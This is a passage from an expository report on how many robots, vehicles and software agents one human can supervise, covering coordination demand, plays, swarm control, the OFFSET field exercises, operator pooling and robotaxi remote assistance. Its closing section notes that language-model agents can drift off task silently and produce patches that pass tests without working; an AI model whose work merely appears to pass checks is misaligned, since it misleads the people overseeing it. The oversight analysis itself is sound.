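The University of Pittsburgh group that ran the search experiments extended the neglect-time model to measure this dependence. They split a robot's neglect time into free time (*FT*), when the operator can do anything, and occupied time (*OT*), when the operator has to control other robots to keep them in step with this one. Coordination demand is the occupied share of neglect time, added up over all the episodes:

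*CD* = Σ*OT* / Σ*NT* = 1 − Σ*FT* / Σ*NT*.

Adding interaction time to the top and bottom gives the share of the operator's time that the joint task takes, which the group called team attention demand:

*TAD* = (Σ*IT* + Σ*OT*) / (Σ*IT* + Σ*NT*).

In an invented example, a robot needs 10 seconds of service and can then run for 40, but the operator must spend 15 of those 40 seconds on its partner. Coordination demand is 15 / 40, or about 0.38, and the joint task takes half the operator's time. That leaves 25 seconds for unrelated robots, enough for two more, so the operator can manage at most four robots, compared with the fan-out of five that the simple equation predicts. The operator may manage fewer if the free time is split into intervals too short to service another robot.

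The group tested the measure with 14 people who had never controlled a robot. Each person had three eight-minute sessions to push a simulated box down a hallway, with a matching puzzle to work on in spare moments. In one session they drove two identical robots by hand. In another they could also set waypoints for the same two robots. In the third they could again set waypoints, but one robot was a less capable model.

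Nobody completed any of the puzzle while driving both robots by hand, so coordination demand was 1, the maximum. Waypoints gave everyone some free time because both robots could move at once. The mismatched pair took significantly more of the operator's attention than the identical pair. But low coordination demand isn't always a good sign. One participant's fell from 0.17 to 0.11 with the mismatched robots, which the researchers attributed to that person accepting a lower standard.

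Their other experiment involved looser cooperation. Nineteen people searched a damaged building with three "explorers", which could map but had no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but couldn't map. To mark a victim, the operator needed an inspector to find the person in an area an explorer had already mapped. In one version the operator coordinated all six robots, and in another each explorer automatically followed its own inspector.

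Automatic following reduced the time people spent controlling robots and the inspectors' coordination demand. People found slightly more victims, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and they explored no more of the building. The researchers had expected coordination demand to predict how many victims people found, but it didn't, apparently because where people chose to search mattered more. Coordination demand is therefore more useful for finding out what takes up an operator's time than for predicting results. The measure should apply wherever one worker's progress depends on another's, as with coding agents that edit the same files.

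### How effort grows with the team

Michael Lewis, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, classified tasks by their command complexity, which is how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. The notation comes from computer science, where *O*(*n*) means that the work grows in proportion to the number of items *n*.

- With *O*(1), effort stays the same however many robots there are. An operator who tells a whole swarm to move north does the same work for 20 robots as for 200.
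- With *O*(*n*), each robot adds the same amount of work. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* associates this class with fan-out, since the operator divides attention among independent robots.
- With *O*(>*n*), each new robot adds more work than the one before, because the operator also has to fit it in with the others. The box-pushing robots belong here.

Effort that grows with the number of pairs of robots uses up an operator's time quickly. In the earlier example, each robot needed one minute in every ten, which gave a fan-out of ten. Suppose the operator must also spend ten seconds per cycle on each pair of robots to keep them out of each other's way. Six robots form 15 pairs, which adds two and a half minutes to the six minutes of ordinary service. Seven robots form 21 pairs and need ten and a half minutes in all, which is longer than the ten-minute cycle, so fan-out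 falls from ten to six.

Automation can move a task from one class to another. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that planning software can bring effort close to *O*(1) by working out the details that the operator would otherwise handle robot by robot. Its example is an interface modeled on the computer games *WarCraft* and *StarCraft*, in which a player can send the same simple order to one unit, a group or an entire army. Such an order saves effort only if the software carries it out reliably, because if half the army gets stuck, the player has to go back to moving units one at a time.

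### Calling a play

A play is a named, prepared team behavior that the operator calls with one command and adjusts with a few settings. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and their colleagues developed the idea in an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of set moves. The operator and the software share a model of the tasks, so the operator can delegate in as much or as little detail as the situation requires. The operator might give only a goal, specify part of a plan, or rule out certain methods, and leave the rest to the software.

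Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe a similar system built for OFFSET, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. They call its plays tactics. One tactic, Surveil, sends aircraft to examine the outside of a building.

The commander wears a virtual-reality headset that displays the area as a model on a table. The commander points a hand controller at a building and picks the Surveil tactic from a menu. The commander can name particular aircraft or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which searches for nearby aircraft with the right cameras, some facing forward to see the walls and one facing down.

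Each aircraft then plans its own route. It climbs above the rooftops and power lines, flies to the building and descends to look for coded tags, which in the exercises stood for clues, hazards and people. The aircraft share a color on the commander's display, and the commander can handle them as one group. If an aircraft's battery runs low, another can take over automatically.

A blocked aircraft first tries to solve the problem itself. If it stays blocked, the commander can issue a Nudge, which makes it climb a set distance and plan a new route, or can stop it and give it another task. If the whole tactic fails, a synthetic voice announces "Surveil failed". The commander can end a tactic early from a side panel. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small changes to it.

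Giving a command to the whole group takes the same effort for two aircraft as for ten. Revising that command may take more effort with a larger group, because the commander often has to find out which aircraft is in trouble and deal with it individually.

### The RoboFlag experiments

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of equal size.

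In the first of three experiments, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. Participants who could delegate through plays won more often and finished sooner. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though they rated their workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces with teams of four and eight robots. Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* explains how the interfaces differed. A play was a behavior such as patrolling the border or circling in defense. A "superplay" combined several plays into a group strategy, such as all-out offense.

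| Robots per command | Waypoints only | Plays only | Superplays only | Operator chooses among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | tested | tested | | |
| All | tested | | tested | |
| Any number | tested | tested | tested | tested |

With four robots, people performed better with the flexible interfaces (bottom row) than with the restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots.

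Flexibility matters most when a play doesn't fit the situation. Suppose an operator sends the whole team to attack and the opponent then attacks too. A flexible interface lets the operator bring two robots back to defend while the others attack. If the interface offers only superplays for the whole team, the operator has to change everyone's orders or accept the risk. Furukawa reports that the restricted interfaces were more vulnerable to unexpected events and to poorly performing automation.

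Furukawa thought that choosing among so many options took too much of the operator's attention with eight robots. He examined this by simulating operators 1,000 times for each interface and team size. Estimated workload was high for the interface with every option, especially with eight robots, much as participants had reported.

This is only weak support for the explanation, because Furukawa built much of it into the simulation. He assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they need to intervene more often with larger teams. For example, for an operator who chose how many robots to command, he set the probability of having to intervene in a play at 10% with four robots and 20% with eight. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent with the workload ratings, but other explanations could be too. For instance, the game itself was more complicated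 with eight robots on each side.

Plays reduced workload compared with waypoints alone, but being able to revise them helped only when the operator had time to do so. Operators who rely on plays could also become complacent or lose practice at manual control, which would make it harder for them to correct a play that doesn't fit the situation.

### Steering a swarm

A play usually assigns jobs to particular robots, whereas a swarm's behavior comes from rules that each robot applies to its neighbors. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) defines robot swarms as large teams whose members interact locally. Their rules can make the whole group gather at one spot or travel together. Researchers call this emergent behavior because no single robot controls it.

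An operator can influence such a group in several ways. Suppose 50 robots have to cross a field, pass through a gate and search the yard beyond it.

With leader control, the operator steers only one robot and the rest follow their neighbors. The group tends to stay together, but the leader's influence takes time to spread, so robots at the back may lose contact if the leader turns sharply or moves too fast.

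With behavior selection, the operator switches the whole swarm between sets of rules, such as "gather", "travel" and "spread out". This takes only a few commands and doesn't depend on any single robot, but the operator has to know which behavior will work and when to switch.

In parameter setting, the operator changes a number in the robots' rules but keeps the rules themselves. Reducing the preferred distance between robots from five meters to two might get them through the gate. This is quick and allows fine adjustments, but the effect can be hard to predict. Robots that keep closer together may also block one another.

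With all of these methods, the effort of giving commands can stay nearly constant, close to *O*(1), as robots are added. The operator is limited by how well they can predict the swarm's response. A leader is probably the most natural choice for guiding the group along a route, while behavior selection suits a mission with clear stages and parameter setting suits small corrections.

Becker and colleagues studied a simpler form of group control in an online game, where every robot received the same push in the same direction and had no autonomy. Players used between 1 and 500 robots to move a large hexagonal block through an S-shaped maze, while the swarm's total area and total force stayed constant. Players were fastest with around 130 robots, although the researchers had expected them to be faster with more. A swarm can therefore have a best size even when its operator does no extra work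 for each robot.

Becker and colleagues also compared ways of displaying a swarm of 100 robots. Players saw every robot, only the average position, or the average position with an ellipse showing how widely the robots were spread. Those with the ellipse finished fastest, and even those who saw only the average finished faster than those who saw every robot. Earlier testers of the game had found it overwhelming to track 100 robots.

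*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Operators supervised four groups of 200 simulated robots, and each group had to choose among several options. Operators performed better with an abstract display of each group than with a display of the individual robots, and the abstract display also reduced the differences between operators.

In another test by Becker and colleagues, players built a small pyramid with 16 robots. Those who could attract the robots to a point finished fastest, and those who could only repel them typically took four times as long. Attraction keeps a swarm together, much as a leader does, whereas repulsion can scatter it. Scattering is useful mainly when the operator wants parts of the swarm to do different jobs.

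These experiments had thousands of players, far more than any other study of fan-out. But players chose whether to take part, and the researchers recorded times only for completed games. If more people gave up with some displays than with others, comparing the displays by these times would be misleading.

### When it helps to wait

An ordinary robot's performance starts to fall at some point after the operator stops attending to it. A swarm, however, may perform better if the operator waits a while before giving the next command. This property, called neglect benevolence, arises because the robots need time to respond to one another and settle into the behavior the operator has selected.

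Suppose the swarm is spread evenly along a line 40 meters wide, facing a wall with a 10-meter gap in the middle. The operator has told the robots to gather, which halves the width of the line every minute. When the operator orders them to advance, they stop gathering and drive straight ahead.

If the operator gives that order immediately, only a quarter of the robots are in front of the gap. After one minute, half are. After two minutes, the line is 10 meters wide and all the robots get through. Waiting four minutes also gets them all through, but two minutes later than necessary.

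The operator therefore needs to know a minimum time to wait before returning to the group, as well as a maximum, after which performance falls below some threshold. The minimum wait can help with fan-out, because the operator can spend those two minutes on another group without losing anything. But an anxious operator with nothing else to do may see a ragged line of robots, conclude that the command isn't working and issue another one, which interrupts the gathering.

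An operator who returns to an ordinary robot too early mainly wastes time, but interrupting a swarm too early can make it perform worse. Researchers wouldn't detect this by measuring when a robot stops doing useful work, so they would have to give the next command after different delays and compare the results.

### The OFFSET field exercises

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was the largest field test of group commands among these studies. According to DARPA, the program began in 2017 and held six field exercises of increasing difficulty. It aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system.

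At the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the Raytheon-led team used swarms with up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles, though not all in the same session. Taranta and colleagues report that one user of the Northrop Grumman system controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon-led swarm. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. The table shows the results for all recorded sessions and for one especially demanding day, when a large group of official visitors watched the first 35 minutes.

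| Period | Estimates | In overload | Share in overload | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% | 54.9 |
| November 16, after they left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% | 48.9 |
| All recorded sessions | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% | 46.6 |

The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

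The scores are only rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model for visual workload, although one commander considered it the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Stress seems to have raised some scores, since the estimates of physical workload were occasionally higher than the commander's movements could explain. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 on a similar scale, well below the sensors' 46.6.

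#### How many robots were working

On November 16, the team planned to launch all 91 real vehicles at once with eight tactics, an average of about 11 vehicles per tactic. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them (81%) took part at some point. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles during the rest of the session.

These totals count every vehicle that took part. The number working at any one moment was lower and fell steeply soon after the launch. Mock hazards disabled many vehicles, which then had to go to a "medic" or return to the launch area. Others blocked one another as they took off. The aircraft batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so no commander could have kept every aircraft flying.

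The commander normally waited for the vehicles to launch and clear most blockages themselves. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and the workload score rose above 60 within minutes. Later tactics for large groups caused further blockages. The commander's early intervention resembles the problem of interrupting a swarm too soon, but Adams and colleagues didn't test whether waiting would have worked better.

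#### What caused the overload

IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders most often became overloaded when they had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles in the launch zone were available. Adams concluded that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought.

Details from the exercise support her. On November 17, high winds and network failures grounded the whole swarm for much of the session. When the commander launched two aircraft as a test, the display failed to show the tactic, and the commander reached an overload score while fixing the software. The highest share of overload in any session, 9.5%, came on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

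However, the team didn't vary the number of robots while keeping the mission the same, so the exercise can't show how much the number matters. More robots mean more blockages and more batteries to check, which may be the main way the number affects the commander.

#### One commander and a large crew

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They used the interface three to eight hours a week, so their results show what expert users can do. Soldiers with a few weeks of training might do much worse.

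They also had a great deal of help from other people, who set out the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area to revive disabled aircraft. In the Northrop Grumman team, a commander planned the mission and a different person gave the commands. A health engineer monitored the network and repaired robots remotely, and an operations officer led the field crew. Taranta and colleagues say they arrived at these roles partly by finding out how much one person could handle without being overloaded.

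They expect field support to become less necessary as the technology matures. Until then, a ratio of 174 vehicles to one user describes how many vehicles one person commanded, and it greatly understates how many people are needed to run them.

### Dividing one command among many robots

A group command can make the fan-out equation produce almost any number. Suppose one command takes a minute and keeps a group of ten robots working for nine more minutes. Dividing the minute among the ten robots gives each an interaction time of 0.1 minutes, so the predicted fan-out is

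*FO* = 9 / 0.1 + 1 = 91.

With a group of 100, it would be 901. The operator is no faster or more attentive in either case and still gives ten commands every ten minutes. The number has grown only because each command goes to more robots. (Ten groups of ten actually make 100 robots. The equation gives 91 because its "plus one" counts a single neglected robot instead of a neglected group.)

It is clearer to calculate how many groups an operator can serve and then allow for robots that need individual help. Suppose each group contains *k* robots and needs one command per cycle. Let *T* be the length of the cycle, *c* the time one command takes, *p* the chance that a robot needs individual help during a cycle, and *h* the time that help takes. Each group then uses *c* + *kph* of the operator's time, so the greatest number of robots is

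*N* = *Tk* / (*c* + *kph*).

The figures in the table are invented and based on a ten-minute cycle, with one minute for each command and one minute for each robot that needs help.

| Robots per group | No robot needs individual help | 1 robot in 20 needs it | 1 robot in 5 needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 50 | 500 | 143 | 45 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 167 | 48 |

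As groups get larger, the time spent on group commands becomes negligible and the limit approaches *T* / (*ph*). This value is 200 robots if one in 20 needs help and 50 if one in five does. With groups of 50 or more, the operator gains more from robots that can recover without help than from a faster way to give commands.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula leaves out the time robots spend waiting for the operator. It also assumes that robots fail separately, but many robots following one command can fail together. For example, aircraft taking off at the same moment can block one another, or a network failure can ground them all.

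### Seeing and directing individual robots

Perkins reports that his extension of Perkins and colleagues' one-to-one model accurately predicted how many robots people kept active, whether they commanded robots individually or in groups. He found that very large teams required group commands, but that with these commands, operators became measurably less able to see what individual robots were doing (observability) and to change it (directability) as the team grew.

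How much this loss matters depends on whether the robots are interchangeable. Becker and colleagues' players could ignore any single robot, since the others could push the block without it, and the players did better when the display didn't show individual robots. In OFFSET, some targets required several robots with particular equipment to act at the same time. An operator who knew only the swarm's average position couldn't tell if one of those robots had a flat battery.

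For each tactic, the Raytheon-led team's interface let commanders either name every vehicle, which gave them close control but took longer, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. Software could keep the delay small by picking out only the vehicles that needed a decision, as long as it could recognize them reliably. Otherwise the commander would have to search through a hundred vehicles for the one that needed a decision.

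## Several operators sharing one fleet

When a fleet needs more attention than one operator can give, an employer can add a second operator. With dedicated assignment, each operator is responsible for particular robots, while with pooling, any operator can serve any robot. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli point out in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* that air traffic control uses dedicated assignment, because each controller has a sector. A telephone call center uses pooling, because a caller goes to whoever is free.

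### What pooling gains

Suppose two operators each have ten robots like those in the earlier queue, with an average neglect time of nine minutes and an average interaction time of one minute. With dedicated assignment, a robot that needs help still waits 2.0 minutes on average. About 22% of the time, one operator is idle while a robot waits for the other. Pooling the robots prevents this by letting either operator help any of them.

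To calculate the pooled wait, let *p*<sub>n</sub> be the probability that *n* of the *N* robots are waiting or being served by *c* operators. Then

*p*<sub>n+1</sub> = *p*<sub>n</sub> × (*N* − *n*) × *IT* / (*NT* × min(*n* + 1, *c*)).

Here *N* − *n* is the number of robots still working, any of which may be the next to need help. The minimum is the number of operators who are busy once it does. After scaling the probabilities to add up to 1, the average number of busy operators is *B* = Σ min(*n*, *c*) *p*<sub>n</sub>, and

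average wait = *N* × *IT* / *B* − *NT* − *IT*.

With 20 robots and two operators, *B* is 1.76 and the average wait is 1.4 minutes. The table compares this pool with the separate teams and with two less favorable versions of the pool.

| Arrangement | Robots working | Average wait | Each operator's utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate teams of ten | 15.0 | 2.0 minutes | 83% |
| One pool of 20 | 15.8 | 1.4 minutes | 88% |
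| One pool, each interaction 6 seconds longer | 15.0 | 1.9 minutes | 92% |
| One pool, one-minute average delay before a request joins the queue | 14.9 | 2.1 minutes | 83% |

Pooling cuts the wait by almost a third, but it adds less than one working robot. Small losses can therefore cancel the gain.

One drawback of pooling is that operators are less familiar with each robot. An operator with ten robots may remember where each one is and what it was doing, while an operator in the pool has 20 to track and may not have seen a given robot for some time. If this adds six seconds to each interaction, the pool keeps no more robots working than the separate teams do.

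Two operators may also respond to the same robot. If this happened with one request in ten, operator time per request would rise by 10%, the same increase as from the extra six seconds. Gao and colleagues prevented this in their experiment by not letting operators take a robot that a teammate was controlling. In the bomb search by Whetten and colleagues, both operators could command the same robot, which followed the latest order.

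Each operator may instead assume that the other will deal with a request. An average delay of one minute is enough to make the pool slightly worse than separate teams. Software can avoid this by assigning each request to one operator, although operators then can't choose which requests to take.

### Two people searching for bombs

Whetten and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second operator without adding robots. Of their 48 participants, 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, most of them married couples. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs used only the six bomb-finding robots, and the others also had the eight mine sweepers. Partners saw the same map and could send each other messages, but had no assigned roles.

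| Average after 20 minutes | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bombs-only task | 5 of 12 | 7.1 of 12 |
| Robots active, bombs-only task | 3.5 of 6 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Mines found, bombs-and-mines task | 28 of 65 | 30.5 of 65 |

Pairs of operators found 42% more bombs and 9% more mines than single operators. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in bombs to task saturation, since there were only five buildings to search. This explanation is uncertain, because the pairs left almost five bombs unfound and more than one robot idle. Only eight individuals and eight pairs did this version, and the difference in bombs found per person wasn't statistically significant.

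The proposed explanation for the mines is task diffusion, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less useful as the task goes on. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, where participants knew to look and where the bomb-finding robots had to pass. After clearing those, operators were left with scattered mines that mattered less. A second operator therefore spent much of the time on the least productive part of the job.

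The benefit to the operators was clearer. In the bombs-and-mines task, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and they reported 27% less time pressure. Each person in a pair also kept at least 35% fewer robots active. Fan-out per operator can therefore fall even as the team achieves more.

#### Specialization

Many pairs divided the work by type of robot. The partner who found more mines averaged 26.1, close to the 28 for a person working alone, and the other partner averaged 4.4. Whetten and colleagues measured specialization as how many more robots of one type one partner kept active than the other. Specialization in mine sweepers correlated strongly with the number of mines the pair found (0.89), but specialization in bomb-finding robots did not correlate with the number of bombs found (−0.04).

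The strong correlation comes from eight pairs, and the measure may account for part of it. A large difference is possible only if at least one partner is running many mine sweepers, and more sweepers should find more mines however the partners divide the other work. To separate the effect of specializing from the effect of running more sweepers, the researchers would have had to assign some pairs to specialize and others to share.

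#### Spare capacity

Whetten and colleagues then simulated operators with time to spare. Each robot's performance rose steadily while the operator worked with it, up to a maximum, and fell steadily when it was left alone. Each robot needed a tenth of the operator's time, so the simple fan-out was ten. Total performance was highest with five robots, when the operator could use some of the free time to return to them before their performance fell to the minimum standard.

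Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication overhead. But two operators provide twice as much labor, and each simulated operator had a separate team, so the result isn't evidence for pooling. It also assumes that extra attention never makes a robot perform worse, which was untrue beyond a certain point in the earlier experiment with region-of-interest control.

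### Assigned robots or a shared pool

The University of Pittsburgh group compared the two arrangements directly. Pairs of people searched for victims with 24 simulated robots, either controlling 12 each or sharing all 24. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes the full study, which tested both arrangements with waypoints set by hand and with automatic path planning.

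Lee and colleagues (2009) reported that when people set the waypoints, the pairs with assigned robots searched a slightly larger area but found no more victims. In *Teams for Teams*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) called the effects of team organization across all four conditions "equivocal".

Wang and colleagues found that pairs sharing the robots later deleted nearly half of the victim markings they had made on the map, compared with about 16% for pairs with assigned robots. Some of these deletions may have been useful corrections, but many probably happened because sharing left operators confused about which victims their partner had already marked.

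The pairs that shared all 24 robots could organize themselves as they liked. Some controlled the whole fleet jointly, some split it into two teams, and some combined the two approaches.

| How pairs organized themselves | Waypoints set by hand | Automatic path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Split the robots | 9 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 4 |
| Controlled all robots jointly | 3 | 8 |

Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs and marked them more accurately, although they also missed more of the victims that appeared on camera. Wang and colleagues took the better results as support for sharing. However, eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic path planning, compared with three of the 12 split pairs, and path planning by itself increased the numbers of victims found and missed. In a separate analysis that accounted for path planning, organization still had an effect on victims found per square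 meter, but it was barely significant (*p* = 0.042). The pairs also chose their own strategies, so people who were better at the task may have been more willing to share.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment at MIT in which the researchers decided which pairs shared robots. Each of the 24 pairs supervised 24 robots with automatic path planning in three 25-minute sessions, either sharing all of them or taking 12 each. Partners could talk to each other in both arrangements.

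| Average per session | Pool | 12 robots each |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking | 178 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time spent driving robots by hand | 1,055 seconds | 1,167 seconds |
| Markings deleted | 8.3 | 6.0 |

Sharing a pool of robots and assigning robots to each operator produced no significant difference in victims found, victims missed, wrong markings or area explored. Operators sharing a pool rated their workload lower, but the difference was significant only for the higher of the two partners' ratings, not for the pair's average. Partners sharing a pool also differed more in how many victims each found. Gao and colleagues infer that the stronger partner took over work from the weaker one, which dedicated assignment prevents.

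These experiments are a poor test of the queueing gain, because the robots seldom needed help. In the Pittsburgh study, the self-guided robots covered as much ground without human help as with it. The operators mainly watched 24 camera feeds, so there were few waiting requests for a free operator to take. Pooling should be more useful where robots stop and request help, which is how robotaxi companies use it.

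### Remote assistance for robotaxis

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists only advise the trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. The other companies described similar limits, except that Tesla's operators can drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

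Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in its letter that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, supporting more than 3,000 vehicles. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle, it sends a request, and software passes it to an available agent with the right certification. The exchange typically lasts seconds. The agent then returns to the pool rather than watching a particular group of cars.

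The agents are only partly pooled. Only a US-based event response team handles collisions, for example, so a free agent in the Philippines can't shorten the queue for that work. The 70 agents include this team, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026).

Tesla's software also assigns requests from a queue. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its agents are at every center. When they have too much to do, Zoox can bring in more agents, move requests to another center or offer fewer robotaxis. The last option is unusual among the systems described so far because it reduces the number of vehicles to suit the operators.

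*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to say how often people intervene. Waymo said only that requests for help per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A car that has requested help may therefore be able to continue without it, unlike the robots in the queueing example.

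The kind of help vehicles need can also change. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share had since fallen to about 6%. If software learns to handle the common, simple cases, cars need help less often, but the remaining requests may take longer. A company that still assumed the old interaction time would then overestimate how many vehicles its staff could support.

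Operators can also make mistakes when they deal only briefly with an unfamiliar vehicle. The senator's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, because the car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all claimed that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. The account doesn't explain why the agent was wrong, so it is unclear whether an agent assigned to that car would have done better.

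### Vehicles per person on shift

Dividing Waymo's 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but this isn't the fan-out of one operator. The ratio depends on which vehicles and agents are counted.

| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | Agents on duty | 43 |
| Vehicles driving at one time | Agents on duty | 23 |
| Whole fleet | Agents employed | 10 |

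The second row uses an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour. Waymo's cars drive four million miles each week, which would take about 267,000 hours at that speed, so about 1,600 cars are driving at any moment. If each agent works 40 hours a week, as assumed in the third row, Waymo needs 294 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock, plus more to cover breaks and vacations. None of the rows includes the people who clean, charge, repair or recover the cars.

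Even the second row shows how many agents Waymo chose to have on duty, not how many cars an agent could support, so it isn't fan-out. Suppose a moving car needed 30 seconds of help after every 30 minutes of driving. The simple equation would give a fan-out of 61, and agents with 23 moving cars each would be busy only 38% of the time. Waymo might want the spare time for busy hours, or to keep waits short.

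The published figures imply an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week in total, while the cars make more than 400,000 paid trips. Even if every agent were always busy, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each trip. Human Progress (2026), a website, argues from the same numbers that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations alone. The limit supports this claim if requests are spread evenly over time, but it would also allow several short requests on every trip.

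The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. Such a legal ratio partly reflects caution and, in China, according to the website, concern about taxi drivers' jobs, so it is weak evidence of how many vehicles one person could support.

### When many vehicles need help at once

Pooling works best when requests are independent, because one operator can then be free while another is busy. A shared cause can make many vehicles need help at once, as when high winds and network failures grounded the whole OFFSET swarm.

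An invented example shows how far pooling can help. Suppose traffic lights fail and each affected car needs an agent's confirmation at every intersection. A car drives for one minute between intersections, each confirmation takes 30 seconds, and the agents have no other work. Once the agents are constantly busy, the average wait is 30 seconds times the number of cars per agent, minus 90 seconds for the drive and the confirmation itself.

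| Cars affected | Agents available | Average wait at each intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in one city | 10 assigned to that city | 13.5 minutes |
| 300 in one city | 70 in a pool | 39 seconds |
| 3,000 in every city | 70 in a pool | 20 minutes |

A shared pool of agents handles a failure in one city much better than dedicated assignment does, because agents elsewhere can help. But cars in the other cities then have to wait behind the affected ones, which dedicated assignment would have prevented. If the whole fleet has the same problem, no agents are free to help.

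If one of Waymo's four operations centers fails, software moves its work to another and the company can call in more agents. This backup keeps the service running when agents are cut off from the cars, but it adds no capacity when the cars generate ten times as many requests.

A company can reduce demand for operators' help, as Zoox does by withdrawing robotaxis, or design vehicles to stop safely when no operator answers. Stopping prevents a slow reply from causing a crash, but it can leave hundreds of vehicles stopped by the road. Motional may send a field crew when remote help fails, but after a widespread failure vehicles would have to wait for those crews too.

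## Estimating neglect tolerance and interaction time for software agents

The software agents considered here are language models with tools for editing files, running commands or sending messages. After one instruction they can write code or do office work for minutes or hours. They can also carry on for a long time after misunderstanding the instruction, and they may not signal that they need help. A robotaxi that can't resolve a situation stops and sends a request, so its company knows when it needed help. An operator with several agents needs to know their neglect tolerance and interaction time, just as an operator with several robots does, but most published figures are only proxies for these times.

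### What the two times mean for an agent

Interaction time is all the time the operator spends on one agent in one episode:

*IT* = writing the task + answering questions + checking the result + correcting it.

Checking includes rereading the conversation to recall what the agent was supposed to do, much as a robot's operator has to recall what the robot was doing. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set up rules and limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Measuring interaction time only from when the agent stops would miss the first three. Setup time can be divided among the tasks that use the setup, so an hour spent on a configuration that lasts for 50 tasks adds 1.2 minutes to each.

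Neglect time ends when the agent stops, drifts off the task, or makes a mistake that would take the operator more effort to repair than to redo the work, whichever happens first. The agent may stop because it has finished, is blocked or is waiting for an answer.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to merge two customer lists, and it matches customers by name instead of account number. After five minutes, the operator could fix this with a one-line correction. After an hour, the agent has built reports and a mailing list from the merged records. Repairing them would take the operator 40 minutes, while deleting everything and restating the task would take ten. Neglect time ended somewhere in that hour, even though the agent kept working throughout.

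### Why a silent error hides the end

A log records when an agent stops, but it doesn't show when the agent made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong column, because the commands before and after look equally normal. The operator discovers the error only when checking the work, and can then place it only between the last version known to be good and the first one known to be bad.

If the operator misses an agent's error, the run counts as a success. Careless checking therefore shortens interaction time and lengthens recorded neglect time, so the operators who check least appear to have the highest fan-out.

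Automatic tests help but don't remove the problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and they cite research on patches that pass tests but don't work properly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, even assignments that OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

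### Turn length

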